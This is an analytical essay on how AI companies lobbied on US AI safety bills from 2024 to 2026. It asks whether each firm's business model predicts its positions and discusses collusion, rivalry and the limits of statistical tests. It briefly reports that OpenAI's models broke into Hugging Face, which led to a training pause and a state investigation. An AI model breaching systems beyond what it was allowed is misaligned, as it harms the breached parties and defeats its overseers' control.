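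A company hoping for the 15 should resist inspection, because inspectors would catch it. Members of a cartel, however, usually want to check on each other. Accepting inspectors is therefore evidence against hidden rivalry but only weak evidence against collusion. Better evidence of collusion would be private messages from before 12 September, or several companies delaying products that pose no particular danger. A company that slows down alone, at real cost, does not fit either theory well.

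The lobbying record fits poorly with the collusion theory. Companies that had secretly agreed to slow down would probably want the same law to hold them to it, but OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over laws in both Boston and Washington. On 29 September OpenAI also presented what Basu calls a "sweeping slate" of more autonomous products, including a personal assistant. This fits a company hoping that others would slow down first better than one that had agreed to slow down itself, although the products must have been in preparation for months.

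Some evidence also counts against hidden rivalry. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators employee-level access without waiting for anyone else, and Amodei writes that they have started work. OpenAI had paused some of its training after its models broke into Hugging Face. Altman also said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". This was less of a sacrifice than it sounds, since the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

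Most likely, the executives were worried, agreeing in public required little of them, and they had not worked out what they were agreeing to.

### Amodei's November proposals

At the end of November, Amodei tried to be more specific in a second essay, which outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

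In September the other chief executives agreed with Amodei within hours. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for his latest proposals. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Two months earlier he had welcomed a pledge that included outside evaluators and audits, so he presumably objects to the government requiring them, or to the speed limit. His charge implies that the rules would help AI companies, whereas Trump complained in September that the regulation AI leaders wanted would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both men could be right only if they had very different rules in mind.

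Sacks's charge deserves an answer because Anthropic would be helping to design rules for its own industry. The proposed speed limit is the rule most likely to affect competition. Amodei suggests that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose the wait is 75 days, and the leading developer builds such a model 90 days before its nearest competitor. If each has to wait after its own breakthrough, the leader can use its model on day 75 and the competitor on day 165, so the lead is still 90 days. If only the first developer to reach a new level has to wait, the competitor can start on day 90, and the lead shrinks to 15 days.

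So the speed limit would either leave the ranking of the large developers unchanged or hurt the leader. Anthropic could still benefit if embedded evaluators were too expensive for smaller companies, or if everyone saved money by racing less. The second possibility is the subscribers' theory, with the government enforcing the deal.

Amodei is open about competing on safety. He calls his strategy a "Race to the Top", and says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He writes that those companies then become more interested in the practice. Because a reputation for caution wins Anthropic staff and customers, it is harder to tell whether the company is acting from belief or rivalry. But a law that forces every developer to adopt a practice takes away Anthropic's advantage in recruiting, so a company that cared only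 about that advantage would keep the practice voluntary. The law would help Anthropic commercially if the practice was costing it more than the reputation was worth.

Anthropic already applies a version of the speed limit internally, which lasts 14 days according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If that limit measures the same thing as the wait Amodei wants in law, the legal wait would be four to six times as long. In earlier fights, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly supported rules that matched what they were already doing, but here Amodei is asking for much more. No one has written a bill yet, however, and the Democrats who will control Congress from January haven't said whether they want such a law.

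## How well each company's business predicts its positions

If a company's business determines its lobbying, someone who knew only how the company makes money should be able to guess its positions. Readers can test this on eight measures from 2024 to 2026. In the table, "Group" means the company took no known position of its own but a trade association representing it did. A dash means neither took a known position.

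| | SB 1047, California | Ten-year ban, Congress | RAISE Act, New York | SB 53, California | SB 3444, Illinois | SB 315, Illinois | Evaluations, Massachusetts | FRONTIER Act, Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | For if amended, Jul 2024; mildly for, Aug 2024 | Against, Jun 2025 | Co-founder critical, 2025 | For, Sep 2025 | Against, Apr 2026 | For, May 2026 | For, Aug 2026 | — |
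| OpenAI | Against, Aug 2024 | Sought relief from state laws, Mar 2025 | For, after it passed in Jun 2025 | For, after signing in Sep 2025 | For, Apr 2026; withdrew, May 2026 | For, May 2026 | Against, Aug 2026 | For parts, Sep 2026 |
| Google | Against unless amended, 2024 | Sought one national law, Mar 2025 | Group: against, 2025 | Group: against unless amended, Sep 2025 | — | Group: critical, May 2026 | Against, Sep 2026 | Group: welcomed it, 2026 |
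| Meta | Objected, Jun 2024 | For, 2025 | Group: against, 2025 | Group: against unless amended, Sep 2025 | — | Group: critical, May 2026 | — | Group: welcomed it, 2026 |
| Microsoft | Group: against, Jun 2024 | For, Jun 2025 | Group: against, 2025 | Group: against unless amended, Sep 2025 | — | Group: critical, May 2026 | — | Group: welcomed it, 2026 |
| xAI | Musk for, Aug 2024 | — | — | — | — | — | — | — |

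Only 22 of the 48 cells record a position that a company or one of its leaders took, and 15 of those are for Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the dates are also inexact. OpenAI sent its objections to the Massachusetts evaluations on 18 and 19 August, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), but the date for Google is only when The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* made Google's opposition public.

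Reducing a letter to "for" or "against" also loses a lot. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, keeps a similar list that runs to late 2025. Its entry on SB 1047 describes OpenAI as objecting to outside evaluations and incident reports, but OpenAI's letter never mentioned them. The list also describes Amodei as defending the states' authority to set safety standards in 2025, although he had offered to trade that authority for a federal disclosure law.

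### How the businesses differ

All six companies run a general-purpose chatbot for the public, as *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) points out, so all are exposed to consumers, but to very different degrees. About 10 per cent of the world's adults had taken up ChatGPT by July 2025, while Anthropic sells mainly to businesses. Consumers' share of revenue would be a better measure of this exposure than the number of users, since most people who use a chatbot don't pay for it.

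OpenAI and Anthropic have supported more safety laws than Google, Meta and Microsoft have, although their businesses give them more reason to oppose such laws. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and Microsoft earns its money from software and cloud computing, so all three could survive without selling AI models. A law that delayed their next model by two months would be a nuisance to them, but OpenAI or Anthropic could lose a good part of a year's growth from the same delay.

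Meta built much of its standing in AI on models that anyone can download. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have also released the weights of some models, usually smaller or older ones, while Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed. OpenAI has the most legal trouble. It faces the wrongful-death suits over ChatGPT and California's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and it is a defendant in the subscribers' antitrust suit along with Anthropic, Google and Musk's company.

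The three giants have been publicly traded for years, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both been preparing to go public. A company about to sell shares has to disclose its legal risks to investors, which gives it a reason to want its liability capped. That fits OpenAI's support for the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444, but not Anthropic's opposition to it.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

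Anthropic has been less careful about annoying the government than a company that depends on government contracts should be. In early 2026 the Defense Department designated it a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work.

Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* lists the questions at the centre of the dispute: whether the military should use large language models in lethal autonomous weapons, what rules should govern AI that processes intelligence, and what a contract clause permitting "any lawful use" allows and who decides. Anthropic sued and in March won a preliminary injunction that protects it while the case continues. The government lifted the June export order on Anthropic's newest models after the company added safeguards, according to a video summary published with Zimmermann's *Pritzker signs bill mandating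 third-party safety audits of AI models* (2026).

Suing a customer as large as the Pentagon puts much more money at risk than endorsing a bill, so Anthropic's lawsuit is decent evidence that its leaders will risk revenue over how people use their models. But a company could feel strongly about weapons and have no particular view on audits, so this evidence applies only partly to the state safety laws.

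The dispute doesn't explain why Anthropic broke with the White House over those laws either, since Amodei had opposed the ten-year ban nine months before the injunction. The company's lobbying may have partly caused the dispute, if officials already resented it. The dispute probably did influence the leaked draft bill's reliance on judges. Anthropic's dependence on the government, or fear of it, seems to predict whom the company trusts to enforce a rule better than it predicts how strict a rule the company wants.

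### A crude rule

The simplest prediction is that a company opposes laws that would cost it money and supports laws that would save it money. If so, it would support the ten-year ban and the Illinois shield and oppose everything else in the table.

This rule correctly predicts 11 of the 22 positions, no better than expected by chance. It is right about all six positions that Google, Meta and Microsoft took themselves, four of OpenAI's eight, and one of Anthropic's seven. The Anthropic match is questionable because it counts co-founder Jack Clark's criticism of the RAISE Act as the company's position. The rule also fails to predict Musk's endorsement of SB 1047, the only position known for xAI.

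Coding the positions differently would change the totals slightly. OpenAI backed SB 53 and the RAISE Act only after they had passed, and if those two count as silence, the rule correctly predicts four of OpenAI's six positions. No reasonable coding makes the rule fit Anthropic. The cost of a law is therefore enough to explain the positions of the three largest companies, but not those of two laboratories and one billionaire.

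### Meta and later misuse

Meta releases open weights, so it should resist any duty that covers what strangers do with its models afterwards. Its record fits well. It objected to SB 1047 on those grounds, and so did the AI Alliance, a coalition to which it belongs, which asked for open-source exceptions "throughout the bill". In Europe, the Future of Life Institute found, Meta lobbied in 2022 and 2023 for an exemption for open-source systems. It was also the only one of the six that refused to sign any part of the European code of practice in 2025. (xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.)

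The prediction also implies that Meta should object less when a bill drops such duties. SB 53 mostly dropped them, and Meta filed nothing against the bill under its own name. After the legislature passed it, Meta called it a step in the right direction. Meta's trade associations still wanted an explicit exemption for modified models, so Meta may not have been sure the duty was gone.

SB 3444 is a minor exception, because Meta's business gave it a strong reason to support the bill, yet it has no known position. Copies of Meta's models are on computers all over the world, so it had more use than almost anyone for a shield against liability for other people's misuse. Meta may have thought the bill was too unlikely to pass to be worth the trouble.

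A bigger problem is that open weights explain too little of Meta's lobbying. The ten-year ban would have stopped states from enforcing many kinds of AI laws, and Meta's super PACs attack "onerous" state AI bills in general. Meta also runs social networks and chatbots for teenagers, which gives it many other reasons to oppose state regulation. Asking for an open-source exemption isn't a reliable sign of an open-weights business either. Google asked the European Union for one in 2021 and got it, though it sells its best models as closed services.

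### OpenAI and Anthropic

In its simple form, the business-model explanation fails to account for how often OpenAI and Anthropic disagree. Both make money in much the same way, by selling access to closed models, so the explanation predicts that they will usually agree. But they took opposite sides on SB 1047, on SB 3444 and in Massachusetts, and in 2025 they gave the federal government different answers about state laws. SB 315 is the only bill in the table that both endorsed before it passed.

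OpenAI has far more consumers than Anthropic, but that difference does little to explain their disagreements. A company with a huge number of ordinary users, some of them children, should worry most about rules on self-harm, companion chatbots and lawsuits by families. OpenAI and Anthropic have fought over rules for catastrophes with at least 100 victims and over who judges whether a model could help build a weapon. Consumer exposure has little to do with either, unless an alarming report from an evaluator would frighten away ordinary subscribers.

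A better explanation of Anthropic's position starts with its customers. A bank or hospital that buys an AI model has a risk department, which might want to see an outside evaluator's report. If so, the Massachusetts evaluations would also serve as sales material for Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses. Anthropic's stated reason, as the Chinese financial site 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026) summarises it, was that the industry should not assess its own safety, a view that a cautious customer would share.

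This explanation is at least possible, but it should apply to other companies too. Google sells cloud services and models to the same banks and hospitals, and it opposed the evaluations. Microsoft has sold to them for decades and has taken no public position. To account for the difference, one would have to add that Anthropic expects better reports than its competitors expect, which makes the explanation partly about rivalry, or about the caution that would lead to better reports.

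### Google between two competitors

Google competes with OpenAI for the public's attention and with Anthropic for business customers. It has the money to use legislation against either rival but doesn't seem to have tried. Its positions all favor fewer state rules.

If Google had wanted to hurt OpenAI, its best opportunity was Illinois's SB 3261, which included child protection duties. Google has no known position on the bill, perhaps because it would have covered Gemini as well. Google's opposition to the Massachusetts evaluations put it against Anthropic but on the same side as OpenAI, which has the bigger chatbot of the two.

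Some AI companies have invested in their rivals. Google has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rents it computing power, so it would lose money if a law badly damaged Anthropic. Microsoft has a similar interest in OpenAI. A company that owns part of a rival has less reason to support a law that would raise the rival's costs. If it doesn't support such a law, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is protecting its investment or is indifferent to the law.

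Google's clearest aim is a national law that overrides the state ones. In May 2026 a nonprofit linked to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days with executives from Google, Nvidia, Dell and others. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act appeared four days after the aides got home and that the trade association praised it. The trip can't have produced the draft, because 269 pages is too much to write in four days, but the industry had been lobbying for something like it for years. The association's campaign did not single out OpenAI or Anthropic.

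SB 315's revenue threshold treats Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the same, so none of them could use it to gain an advantage over the other two. Critics nonetheless complained that the law "picks winners" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*).

### What researchers have found

Most researchers on this subject treat AI companies as one industry and study whether it gets the rules it wants. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, come closest to asking about motives. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, who were mostly American and included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The experts were shown a list of ways that companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. They named agenda-setting, meaning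 control over which problems and solutions officials discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews. They named direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in 10, and donations and gifts in only 4.

The experts mostly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted it. An economist said that regulatory barriers to entry don't matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training keeps newcomers out anyway. A think-tank executive said that developers did not yet have businesses worth protecting. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) claims more broadly that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for regulatory barriers to entry in recent decades.

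A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues in an interview that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, which saves them new spending and forces competitors to meet the same standard. Anthropic's later endorsement of SB 53 and OpenAI's later requests to California both seem to fit this description well. But the staffer described both a business motive and a rivalrous one, and the companies' positions alone don't show how much the rivalry mattered.

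The study is dated because its interviews took place in January and February 2024, when the debate included almost no frontier safety bills. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February. The developers have since become large businesses, so the think-tank executive's reason for doubting that they want protection no longer holds. The sample wasn't random, and the counts measure what came to experts' minds after they had read a list, not how often companies do these things or whether it works.

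Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that safety technology can itself be a form of lobbying. They borrow the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. File-sharing networks avoided copyright law through their design. Yew and Judge add that a technology can also help change the law or stop one from passing. Their main example is AI model testing. Companies describe their tests as rigorous when explaining why their voluntary safety frameworks can be trusted, but as "nascent" when explaining why legislators should wait. As examples of the latter, Yew and Judge quote Amodei's 2024 letter on SB 1047 and a 2023 OpenAI submission.

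Both descriptions can be honest, because a test may be good enough to guide a company's engineers and still too unreliable to decide whether the company pays a fine. Yew and Judge don't claim that the tests fail or that the companies are lying. They use public documents to show what function a technology could serve, which can't establish why a company built it, and they chose their examples to illustrate the argument. Their argument almost perfectly fits OpenAI's 2025 request that California count a voluntary testing agreement as compliance. It fits Anthropic's position in 2026 less well, since Anthropic was asking Massachusetts to make outside testing compulsory. Yew and Judge also compare paid evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that banks hired to rate their own bonds, and that warning applies to the Illinois audits, which both companies supported.

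Statistical work on influence has been limited to public comments, which provide plenty of text to count. Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources that commenters cited and checked its output against documents they had labelled by hand. They found that a small cluster of organisations produced more than half of all self-citations. This shows who submits what evidence to an agency but not what officials did with it, and none of this work covers a state legislature. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and argues that the companies' influence over regulation threatens the rule of law. Even if that is right, the companies could have that much influence and still disagree about every bill in the table.

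### Six companies and eight bills

A regression of the companies' positions on their features can't show which feature matters, because there are too few companies. There are six features to consider: consumer exposure, open weights, lawsuits, other lines of business, dependence on government and plans to go public. With only six companies, some weighting of these features will almost always reproduce the positions exactly, even if the positions are shuffled at random.

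Testing one feature at a time isn't much better. Suppose three of six companies have a feature, and those same three are the only ones that oppose a bill. There are 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so a perfect match would happen by luck one time in 20. Someone who tried six unrelated features like this would find at least one perfect match by luck about a quarter of the time. The evidence from Meta is weaker still. If only one company relies on open weights and only one takes the hardest line, they will be the same company by luck one time in six.

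More bills add less than one would hope, because a company's positions resemble each other. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations a group of similar ones is worth with the formula

effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of observations in the group and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. If a company's positions on eight bills have a correlation of 0.8, they are worth 8 / 6.6, or about 1.2 independent positions. Six companies would then supply about seven observations in total, even if every cell in the table were full. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but the true figure is unlikely to be small.

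The bills also resemble each other. Capitol News Illinois reported that legislators modelled SB 315 on the New York and California laws "at the urging of industry lobbyists", to create a "de facto" national standard. The companies therefore helped choose the bills now available for testing how well their businesses predict their positions. They also chose when to stay silent, so the missing positions can't be treated as missing at random. Meta's silence on the Massachusetts bill might mean that it was indifferent, or that Google and OpenAI were already lobbying for the outcome it wanted.

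The biggest obstacle to a statistical test is that several explanations apply to the same few companies. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, published the first safety framework, has leaders who warned early about catastrophe, and is in a legal fight with the administration. Any of these could explain its support for a strict bill, and there is no company with only some of these traits to compare it with. Meta is the company most committed to open weights and also has the largest social networks, so either could explain its positions.

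Changes within one company are more useful evidence than comparisons between companies, because most features of the business stay the same while one changes. Meta could provide the clearest case. If it stopped releasing the weights of its best models but opposed duties on later misuse as strongly as before, open weights would be a poor explanation for its earlier opposition.
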